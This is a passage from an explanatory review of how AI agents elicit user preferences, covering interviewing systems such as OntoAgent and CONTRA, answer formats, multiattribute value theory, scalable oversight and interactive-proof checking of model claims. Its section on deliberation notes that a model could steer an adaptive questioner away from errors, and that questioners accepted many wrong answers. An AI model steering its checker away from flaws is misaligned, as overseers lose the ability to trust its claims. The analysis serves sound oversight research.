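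The agent must still choose what to teach, because no customer wants an explanation of 77 features. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code" to prevent faults when people construct preferences. An experiment could help write one for AI agents. Researchers could give similar customers different sets of true explanations, compare what they buy, and ask a few months later whether they would buy it again. If the purchases depended mainly on which explanations people had received, the agent would be making much of the decision by choosing what to explain.

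## Which questions to ask, and in what form

People lose patience or start answering carelessly when asked too many questions, so a questioner has to choose them well. In the website study, a language model generated the topics for each new request. Other researchers have prepared the topics in advance, or discarded questions whose answers would make no difference. Closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions or choices from a fixed list, take seconds to answer but cover only what the questioner thought of. Open questions let people raise anything they can put into words.

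### Working from a prepared list of topics

Analysts who interview clients about new software tend to cover the same ground each time, moving from broad areas to details. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, built an interviewing agent called OntoAgent to imitate this. It takes its questions from a tree with three levels:

| Level | Source | Examples for websites |
|---|---|---|
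| Aspects | Experts | Interaction, content, style |
| Dimensions | A model reading website descriptions | Login, search, display |
| Slots | The same | Under search: filtering options, sorting rules |

The tree, which Jin and colleagues call an "experience ontology", comes from written descriptions of websites, not from records of interviews. A model fits each description into the tree, adding a new dimension only when no existing one fits. It also drafts a question for each slot, which is closed ("Do you need ...?") if the description only mentions a feature and open ("What ...?") if it gives details.

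The interview then goes as follows:

1. OntoAgent ranks the topics by their relevance to the user's first request.
2. Before each question, it ranks the remaining slots in the current branch again, using what the user has said since.
3. It asks about the slot at the top.
4. If the user rejects a feature, such as login, it drops every slot under that feature.
5. After several fruitless questions about one aspect, it asks whether the user has any other requirements there. If not, it drops the whole aspect.

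Dropping branches saves time, but a user who says no to login may not realise that saved searches usually depend on it.

Jin and colleagues tested OntoAgent on 101 website requests with a simulated user and at most 20 turns. Coverage is the share of the hidden requirements that the interview brought out:

| Interviewer | Interaction | Content | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 0.19 | 0.13 | Below 0.01 | 0.13 |
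| Best earlier method, which uses a list of common interviewing mistakes | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| OntoAgent | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Most of OntoAgent's lead over the best earlier method comes from style, one of the three aspects that experts wrote into the tree. It scored slightly lower than that method on content, although the paper reports that it scored highest on all three aspects. The benchmark sorts its hidden requirements under the same three aspects, so the interviewer started with an outline of the answer, as with the five headings of the website tree. A reminder to ask about colours and layout might have helped the earlier method nearly as much.

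The list also needs a sensible order. With the tree but no ranking or dropping of topics, coverage was 0.41, below the best earlier method. The initial ranking raised it to 0.58, the repeated ranking to 0.64, and dropping rejected topics to 0.69. Lengthening the list by building the tree from 15 descriptions of each type of site instead of five raised coverage to 0.73, but with 20 descriptions the useful questions started to come later in the interview.

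Six students with software engineering backgrounds also played clients, such as the owner of a hair salon, and rated four interviewers. They gave OntoAgent 5.87 out of 7 for effectiveness, compared with 5.11 for the next best. That is encouraging, but the students were rating how the interviews felt, and nobody checked what the interviews had missed.

### Asking only what would change the program

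A complete list still contains questions that aren't worth asking. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove them when the task is to write a program. The method writes one version of the program for each of two answers to a question, then checks whether the choice of answer makes a difference.

During discovery, a model proposes questions in rounds. In each round, it generates questions once with the existing list and once without it, then merges duplicates. It stops when two rounds in a row add no new questions, or when it reaches a set limit. Each question gets two plausible answers, A and B.

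**Qualification.** The model discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour. It also discards those that the request already answers, but only if it can quote the words that answer them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume answer A and three that assume answer B, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. The question survives if, for some input x,

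o_A(x) ≠ o_B(x)

where o_A(x) is the output on which at least two of the three programs for answer A agree, and o_B(x) is the same for B. Requiring two to agree makes it less likely that a bug in one program will look like a real difference.

**Selection.** The model picks the most useful surviving question, reads the answer, and decides whether to ask another. It can ask at most five.

The earlier request to remove duplicates from a list could mean keeping one copy of a repeated number or removing every copy. Programs that do one give different outputs from programs that do the other, so a question about which is wanted is kept. A question about what to call the function would be dropped, because the name doesn't affect the output.

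Fang and colleagues used 419 incomplete programming requests, each with a reference list of the questions that matter, and 80 complete ones. Precision is the share of the questions asked that matched a new item on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the method covered. These are averages over four language models:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Questions asked per reference question (estimate) |
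|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to ask | 42% | 19% | 0.5 |
| A second model reviews that decision | 33% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Ask when sample programs disagree (ClarifyGPT) | 17% | 28% | 1.7 |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 0.8 |

The paper doesn't report how many questions each method asked, so the last column gives rough estimates, calculated by dividing recall by precision. CONTRA found more of the important questions than ClarifyGPT, though it asked roughly half as many questions in total. It still missed most of the important ones, and more than half of its questions were not on the list.

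The check on the program's behaviour contributed less than two other steps. Using GPT-5-mini, the researchers removed one step at a time and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 fell from 35.4% to 32.6% without the behaviour check, to 29.1% without the check for questions that the request already answers, and to 26.7% without the final selection. The last two steps require only careful reading, so they could also work for designing a website or planning a holiday, where nobody can run the alternatives.

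### What a question is worth

Better questions improved the programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA covered 37% of the reference questions, compared with 15% when the model decided for itself, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. This is probably because the models often guess what the user wants. A question can pass CONTRA's test because two answers lead to different programs, even if almost everyone would give the answer the model had already assumed.

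The value of a question therefore depends on more than whether the answer matters. A simple estimate is:

value = (chance that the model's guess is wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) − (cost of answering)

Suppose the model's guess is right for 95% of shop owners. If a wrong guess means an hour of rework, asking saves three minutes on average, so a ten-second question is worth it. But if the owner could fix the mistake in a minute, asking saves only three seconds on average and isn't worth it. CONTRA treats all differences in output alike, so a question about date format passes as easily as one about deleting customers' records.

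*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) comes closer to the first part of this formula. Its method simulates possible answers and favours questions that would most reduce the system's uncertainty. This avoids questions with predictable answers, but it doesn't account for how much damage a wrong guess would do.

Some decisions come up only during the work. Fang and colleagues also made a plugin for Claude Code that lists such decisions afterwards, using the agent's report and an independent review of the code. In one demonstration, after the agent reported that it had finished adding support for a compression format to a software library, the plugin listed five decisions, including that the feature needed a newer version of another library than the package required. Across 40 tasks, 116 of the 262 decisions it listed came only from the independent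 review. A user who can't read code would at least learn that these decisions exist.

### Questions compared with prompts people write themselves

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, expressed the trade-off for a whole interview. The best way of questioning is the one that minimises

α × (the person's effort) + β × (how far the model's decisions differ from the person's)

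where α and β set the relative importance of the two. They then compared several ways of finding out what 388 people wanted, in one of the first experiments of this kind with large language models. Each person had up to five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a prompt. Others answered questions from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

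| Form | Example for articles |
|---|---|
| Example judgement | Would you read this article about fusion cuisine? |
| Yes or no | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? |
| Open | What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them? |

Afterwards, people judged a set of new cases and GPT-4 predicted their answers. The main score was the gain in the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, averaged over the five minutes, so methods that worked quickly scored higher.

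Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts on all three subjects, although the difference for moral judgements could be due to chance. In the conference version, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025), open questions did significantly better than prompts on articles and email addresses and about as well on moral judgements. People generally found yes-or-no questions and example judgements less mentally demanding than writing a prompt. The study had only 19 to 31 people for each method and subject, so it can't reliably rank the three forms of question.

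Questions helped because the prompts people wrote left out some of their preferences. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the prompts than with no information. People also overestimated how well their prompts covered their preferences. For articles, they rated the coverage 5.3 out of 7 at first, and 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

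The yes-or-no questions were less restrictive than they sound, because people could type any reply. When GPT-4 asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters, one participant said yes to subdomains and the underscore but no to the plus sign, and most of that detail would have been lost if the only options were "yes" and "no" buttons.

Li and colleagues later had a newer model, GPT-4o, make predictions from the same transcripts. Open questions still beat the alternatives on articles but fell behind on email addresses, because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. One person had answered no when asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign. GPT-4o therefore predicted that they would reject user@domain.edu, but they accepted it, as GPT-4 had predicted.

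An open answer can also sidetrack the questioning. When a participant told another model, Mixtral, that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, nearly all its questions for more than ten turns were about that. The participant finally asked to talk about running, and Mixtral responded with a question about how running might help in an emergency. The researchers had dropped free conversation early on because GPT-4 drifted in similar ways. A list of topics, arranged as a tree for example, would make such drift less likely.

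*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024), which shares several authors with the earlier work, notes that language models struggle to measure their own uncertainty and to ask informative questions. It therefore uses Bayesian methods, which keep explicit probabilities for what the person might want and update them after each answer.

### Rating, choosing and ranking

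Closed questions also take different forms. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026; written in 2022) compared six ways of answering. The 360 participants guided a system that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs, and it produced new versions after each answer, for up to 20 rounds. Some people rated one version at a time, some chose between two, some rated four, and others ranked four. Of the three kinds of ranking, one forbade ties, one allowed them, and one also let people place the versions on a scale from terrible to excellent. Everyone could answer "I don't know".

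Rating a single version worked worst. People needed more rounds than when they chose between two versions, and they even took longer to rate one photograph than to choose between two. It is hard to say how good a picture is without something to compare it with.

Choosing between two was fastest per round, but ranking produced more information for the time. The paper's statistical model implies these approximate times:

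| Task | Choose between two | Rank four on a scale | Ranking time per pair compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40 seconds | 67 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Photographs | 7 seconds | 22 seconds | 4 seconds |

Ranking four items gives six pairwise comparisons, which explains the last column. These times come from fairly careful participants, since Ou and colleagues excluded many of the original 635, including those who answered implausibly fast.

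People reported more ties when they ranked four versions on a scale than when they chose between two. However, four versions form six pairs that can tie, while two versions form only one. Based on the rates in the paper's models, the extra pairs could explain the whole difference for summaries but not for photographs.

The clearest result is that people chose "I don't know" most often when they had to rank without ties. For summaries, they chose it about seven times as often as with the scaled ranking. They presumably knew that two versions were equally good and had no other way to say so. A questioner that explains more after every "I don't know", as the website system does, would end up explaining things to people who already understand them. An "about the same" option would prevent this. Ratings are ambiguous in a similar way, because a slider left in the middle can mean "average" or "no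 idea".

Ou and colleagues recommend the scaled ranking when the system can ask only a few questions, and a choice between two options when speed matters most. Their claim that the scaled ranking led to better results than all the other formats holds for photographs but not for summaries. For summaries, their table shows a higher estimated benefit for choosing between two options, and no clear difference between the scaled ranking and the other rankings.

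### The case for mixing closed and open questions

*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what closed questions can and can't do. A robot has to find a particular cabinet in a building that contains several. It first looks for about five candidates, then asks yes-or-no questions about how they differ, such as whether the right one has a television on top. In one set of tests with a simulated user, it found the right object 23.7% of the time. A version that gathered candidates in the same way but asked open questions succeeded 17.5% of the time and needed answers about a hundred times as long. In a separate study, real people also preferred the yes-or-no questions.

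Besides saving typing, closed questions may produce more accurate answers. *Choose, Don't Label* reports accuracy gains of 52% and 60% from multiple choice on two kinds of image task, although choosing took slightly longer than the alternative.

However, the robot's questions work only because it has already seen the cabinets. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining candidates, so five questions can pick one cabinet out of 32, but no number of questions will find a cabinet that isn't among the candidates. Kwon and colleagues have the robot look for another cabinet when an answer rules out all the ones it has found. A questioner could likewise treat "none of these" as a sign that its list is incomplete, and write new options instead of moving on.

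Adding "other" to a list is a weaker safeguard. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) classifies such a question as open, since the answer can fall outside the listed options. But people still have to notice what is missing and describe it, which is harder than picking a listed option. People with nothing to add can ignore a text box beside every closed question, and the participant with views on the underscore shows that some people will use it.

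The two forms therefore suit different points in an interview. An open question at the start lets people say what they already know they want before the options influence them. Closed questions can then settle the details and bring up things the person would not have thought of. Another open question at the end of each topic catches what the closed questions left out. OntoAgent does something similar when it asks for other requirements before it moves on from an aspect. People who can't yet put their wishes into words will get little from open questions and may need to see examples first.

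None of these studies compared a mixed interview with a purely closed or purely open one on the same topics, so the case for mixing rests on the weaknesses of each form. Zhou and colleagues' test of closed questions without a tree doesn't show whether mixing is better either, because its baseline is doubtful.

Open questions are most worth the extra effort when a standard list is most likely to be incomplete. Login pages differ little between sites, so a few options will usually do. It is much harder to predict what sets a newspaper apart from its competitors. When the website system asked about that, it offered four options, none of which was the fact-checking service in the hidden document. The user could have mentioned fact-checking in response to an open question such as "What should readers get here that they can't get elsewhere?", though answering would have taken longer.

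## When separate answers add up to the whole goal

A questioner can get honest answers to sensible questions and still combine the answers into something the user does not want. Whether this happens depends on how the user's preferences about one part relate to the other parts. Decision theorists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly to help people choose between options that differ in several ways, such as jobs with different salaries and locations.

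### When adding works

The simplest way to combine separate judgements is to add them. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the standard formula for an option with n parts, x₁ to xₙ:

value = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here, vᵢ scores part i from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), and the weight λᵢ reflects how much it matters to move that part from worst to best. The weights add up to 1. If a restaurant owner's preferences about a website fit this formula, a questioner can ask about the menu, the booking system and the photographs separately, in any order, and add up the results.

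With three or more parts, preferences fit the formula only if they have a property called mutual preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. It means that however some of the parts are fixed, the person ranks the possibilities for the remaining parts in the same order. For example, if the owner prefers a plain menu with online booking to an illustrated menu with telephone booking, they must prefer it whether the site is in one language or four. Given some technical conditions, any preferences over three or more parts that have this property fit the formula. With only two parts, the formula also requires a condition on how the trade-offs between them fit together.

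Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that picking a favourite for each part requires only that each single part be independent of the rest, not that groups of parts be. The combination of all the favourites is then at least as good as any other. Even this weaker condition often fails. For example, a diner who likes red wine with beef and white wine with fish can't pick a favourite wine before choosing the food.

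The user's favourite options must also be available together. If they aren't, as with the cheap room without stairs in Lisbon, the questioner needs to know how much of one thing the user would give up for another.

Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a way to find this out, called even swaps, using the example of a consultant choosing an office. The consultant drops the clearly worse offices, which leaves three, one with a commute five minutes shorter than the other two. The consultant decides that 8 percentage points more clients nearby would make up for losing those five minutes, and adjusts both figures for that office. All three offices now have the same commute, so the consultant can ignore it. After three more such trades, one office is better than the last alternative on everything that still differs. The method works for a short list, but the questions are hard, and a new office on the market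 would require more of them.

### Two choices that depend on each other

Suppose someone wants a discussion site for people with a rare illness. It can be open to everyone or invitation-only, and it can have moderators or not. An open site with moderators would reach the most people safely. A private group without moderators would be nearly as good, because members would trust one another and talk freely. The person values the four possible sites as follows:

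| | With moderators | Without moderators |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 10 | 0 |
| **Invitation-only** | 5 | 8 |

Preferential independence fails here because the person prefers open access if there are moderators and invitation-only access if there are none. No additive formula can produce both preferences, because open access would have to score both higher and lower than invitation-only access.

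The questioner asks about access, and the user pictures a site without moderators and picks invitation-only. It then asks about moderation, and the user pictures an open site and picks moderators. Each answer is right for the site the user had in mind, and the two look clear and consistent in the record, but the combination is worth only 5.

Carrying the first answer into the second question prevents this mismatch, but the same preferences can then lead to different sites depending on which question comes first. If the questioner starts with access, the user chooses an invitation-only site, then chooses no moderators, and gets a site worth 8. If the questioner starts with moderation, the user chooses moderators, then open access, and gets a site worth 10.

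The order matters because the user pictured something different for each opening question. If they had pictured moderators when the questioner first asked about access, they would have chosen an open site and ended up with 10 in that order too. A questioner can affect the result just by mentioning a default. Stating the assumption in the question ("If volunteers check every post, who should be able to join?") would help by letting the user object to it.

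Shared context still does not guarantee the best result. Once the user has chosen an invitation-only site without moderators, opening it to everyone would reduce its value from 8 to 0, and adding moderators would reduce it to 5. The user will therefore confirm either choice if asked about it again with full context. The site can reach a value of 10 only if the user opens it to everyone and adds moderators at the same time.

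Bouyssou and Pirlot say that many authors blame such failures on a poor division into parts. The questioner could replace both questions with one: "To prevent abuse, should the site check posts, vet members, do both, or do neither?" The user would pick checking posts and get the best site. But to write that question, the questioner must first notice that the two choices are connected.

### When ratings don't add up

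Some methods ask people to rate the possibilities for each part, not just choose one. Smith and Dyer explain that adding such ratings usually requires another condition, difference independence, which means an improvement in one part is worth the same whatever the other parts are like.

Their example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length in years, with spending held constant. If an analyst asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6. But better health is worth more to this person in a longer life, so adding separate ratings for quality and length can put lives in the wrong order. The person's formula gives 1.4 for 49 years at a quality of 0.2 and 1.8 for nine years at 0.6, so they prefer the nine years. If the analyst rates quality and length separately and weights them equally, the 49 years come out slightly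 ahead. This happens even though the person's preferences have mutual preferential independence.

Smith and Dyer recommend checking two conditions with the person: that trade-offs between two parts don't depend on the other parts, and that the benefit of improving one part doesn't depend on the others. They note that practitioners commonly score parts separately without mentioning the second condition.

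The alignment score in the website study is also additive, with the same weight for every requirement. Suppose the hidden goal is the open site with moderators. An invitation-only site with moderators and an open site without them each meet one of the two requirements and score 0.5, but the second is worthless to the user. The invitation-only site without moderators scores 0, although the user values it at 8. When choices depend on each other, the alignment score can therefore be higher even when a site is worse for the user.

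### How errors and questions accumulate

Even when the parts are independent, a long series of answers is likely to contain mistakes. Suppose a user gives 20 answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The average score is still 90%, but only about 12% of the documents are free of errors, and the average document has two. Each answer would need to be right about 99.5% of the time for a document to have a 90% chance of being free of errors.

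The average is a reasonable guide if each mistake does only a little harm, such as a colour the restaurant owner doesn't like, but a poor one if a single mistake can ruin the result. On a site that stores medical records, a wrong answer about who can open them may matter more than the other 19 answers together.

In practice, errors are often related. If all 20 answers depended on the same understanding of the request, they could all be right 90% of the time and all wrong the other 10%. Average accuracy would be the same as with independent errors, but failures would be rarer and much worse. A tree that adapts its questions to early answers makes its errors more like this.

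Asking more questions could reveal some of these problems, but the number of requests grows quickly. A tree with five branches, four leaves on each branch and three questions per leaf makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 requests. In the study by Ou and colleagues, people needed about seven seconds to choose between two photographs and 40 seconds to choose between two summaries. At those speeds, 60 requests would take seven minutes for photographs and 40 minutes for summaries.

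Those 60 answers form 1,770 pairs, any of which might conflict, but only 60 of the pairs belong to the same leaf. A questioner that sees one leaf at a time, without the earlier answers, would therefore miss almost any conflict between two answers.

### Why comparing versions of each part is not enough

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) examine when feedback on parts is enough to train a model on work too long for people to judge as a whole. Their study is mathematical and has no human participants.

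One example is a model that learns to write argumentative essays. A high-level policy chooses the next argument, and a low-level policy writes the passage that makes it. If an essay has H arguments of L words each, people can give reliable feedback only on a sequence no longer than the larger of H and L. With ten arguments of 200 words, they can judge one passage or an outline of all ten arguments, but not the whole 2,000-word essay.

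Yan and Lipton assume that each choice of argument defines a clear target, which is the essay so far with that argument added, and that some low-level policy can always reach it. Training rewards a passage for its quality and gives a large bonus for reaching the target. Without the bonus, the model might learn to write elegant passages that leave out an argument that the rest of the essay depends on.

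If people give numerical ratings, ratings of the passages alone are enough. The result concerns regret, which is the total reward the model loses during training compared with the best policy that uses the same division into arguments. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Yan and Lipton prove that

total regret ≤ sum over all subtasks of (regret on the subtask + HL√N)

where N is the number of times the model attempted that subtask. With a standard learning algorithm, the total grows with the square root of the number of essays, so four times as many essays halve the limit on the average loss. Losses on different passages add up instead of multiplying, which partly answers the question that Leike and colleagues left open about whether small mistakes would grow.

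This doesn't contradict the 12% calculation, because regret measures average performance, not the chance that every passage is right. The model also improves over many essays, whereas a website owner normally goes through the questions once.

Comparisons contain less information than ratings. Suppose people compare versions of a passage about cost, and separately compare versions of a passage about safety. Readers might care so much about safety that any passage on it adds five points to the essay, but this wouldn't change which safety passage people prefer. The comparisons would have the same results if readers cared about cost instead. An algorithm that uses these comparisons to choose between the cost and safety arguments must therefore make the same choice in both situations, so it loses five points in one of them, however many comparisons it has.

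People may therefore need to compare outlines as well as passages, which means imagining how the passages will turn out. They can assume the model will write as well as it currently does, which is accurate but requires them to keep track of a model that is still improving. Or they can assume it will write every passage perfectly, which is easier but biases the feedback. In Yan and Lipton's bounds, halving the part of the error that depends on passage comparisons takes four times as many of those comparisons under the first assumption and 16 times as many under the second. People don't need to compare outlines when passage comparisons already cover everything that distinguishes the outlines.

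The website tree has a similar gap. A user who has picked a favourite design for the comments section and another for the video page hasn't said which of the two to build if there is only enough money for one. The questioner needs to ask that separately.

The guarantee has limits even in theory. It compares the model only with the best essay policy for a given way of dividing the work, so a poor division can still lead to poor essays. The cap on how much people can judge also counts only the length of the new passage, but they may need to know the earlier text to judge it, as the book summaries showed.

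### Checks that a conversation cannot steer away from

Adapting questions to earlier answers saves time, but it also lets those answers determine what the questioner never asks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a related problem in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a person questions a language model about a claim and must decide whether to accept it. They build on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a limited verifier questions a much more powerful prover.

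In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser checks this as follows:

1. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap.
2. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.
3. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the claim. If it passes, the evidence for the claim increases by an amount fixed before the round.
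4. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the organiser runs out of rounds first, they reject it.

If a schedule with 100 requirements has a conflict, a random check has at least a 1% chance of picking a requirement that fails, regardless of the model's answers. If the organiser instead chose what to check based on those answers, they could lead the organiser to sessions without conflicts. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the limit on a false claim's chance of passing to hold after every possible conversation.

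One way to meet this requirement is to mix the two kinds of question. Before each round, the organiser sets a probability λ of asking about a random requirement, and otherwise follows the conversation. The model must not know which kind of question it has received. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability c, and the list has J requirements, each round exposes a false claim with a probability of at least

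c × λ ÷ J

The follow-up questions may find conflicts too, but they don't count towards this guarantee.

In this example, the organiser needs 1,663 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. This assumes 100 requirements, a 90% chance of checking correctly and a random question in one round out of five. If every question is random, the organiser still needs 332 passed checks. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

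Random checks work far better when any check can reveal an error anywhere. The paper's example is multiplying two large tables of numbers. A quick random test catches a wrong product at least half the time, wherever the mistake is. Under the paper's assumptions about human reliability, five such tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the whole multiplication. But if Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, the risk from redoing it falls to 3.4%. Splitting therefore helps only if the small checks are much easier than the large one, and nobody measured how difficult people find either.

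More checks also make it harder to accept a true claim. In every round, the model has to supply the right information and the person has to check it correctly. The guaranteed chance of acceptance is the product of these probabilities, so if each of ten rounds has a 90% chance of success, the guaranteed chance is only about 35%. Ought's judges accepted a claim only if every step passed, and they rejected more than half of the true claims, probably for a similar reason.

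Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model defended an answer and another questioned it freely, without the random checks or the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended and Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of correct first answers and 15% of wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Questioning that sounds careful may therefore provide little protection against wrong answers when the questioner doesn't know the subject well enough.

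The guarantees apply to one fixed claim, so a revised answer starts a new review. They also do not cover questions about what a person wants, because there is no independent fact to check the answers against. But checking whether a requirements document follows the user's recorded answers is much closer to the schedule problem. With 60 recorded answers and the same settings as before, fully random checking would take 199 passed checks, so checking each answer once makes more sense.

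Reserving some questions could still help with preferences, though without the guarantee. A questioner could take one question in five from the original tree, including the branches it has since deleted. An early misunderstanding would then be less likely to remove every question that might reveal it.

### Combinations, second thoughts and a final review

The most direct way to handle choices that depend on each other is to ask about combinations of them. If the questioner describes all four versions of the discussion site, the user can pick the best one. This works only for a few choices at a time, since 20 yes-or-no choices have more than a million combinations. The questioner should save these questions for choices it has reason to think are connected, such as security and ease of use, and ask them before other answers depend on the result. It will still miss connections that are specific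 to the user.

Reopening earlier answers takes less work, because the user revisits only the ones that a later answer calls into question. Aporia's editable decisions allow this, while the website tree's closed nodes do not. If the user has ended up with an invitation-only site with moderators, worth 5, changing either answer improves it, but the questioner must update the record before asking about the other. If it asks about both using the old record, the user will choose open access because the site has moderators, and no moderators because it is invitation-only. The result is an open site without moderators, worth 0. If the user has instead ended up with the private group worth 8, reopening one answer at a time brings no improvement.

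A final review of the whole plan can catch problems that don't belong to any single part, such as an excessive total cost or an itinerary that would exhaust the family. But a long document is hard to evaluate, which is the difficulty that small questions were meant to avoid. The user may also approve a site worth 8 because it looks good and they haven't seen the one worth 10.

The review would be more useful if the user compared two short outlines. For the discussion site, one could describe a private group without moderators and the other an open site with them. Yan and Lipton's argument supports this, since comparing whole plans can provide information that comparing options within each part doesn't. The outlines should differ in several connected choices, because changing only one would leave the user stuck at 8. They should also include realistic demands, such as the moderators' weekly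 hours, so that the user doesn't judge an open site by how it would run with perfect moderators.
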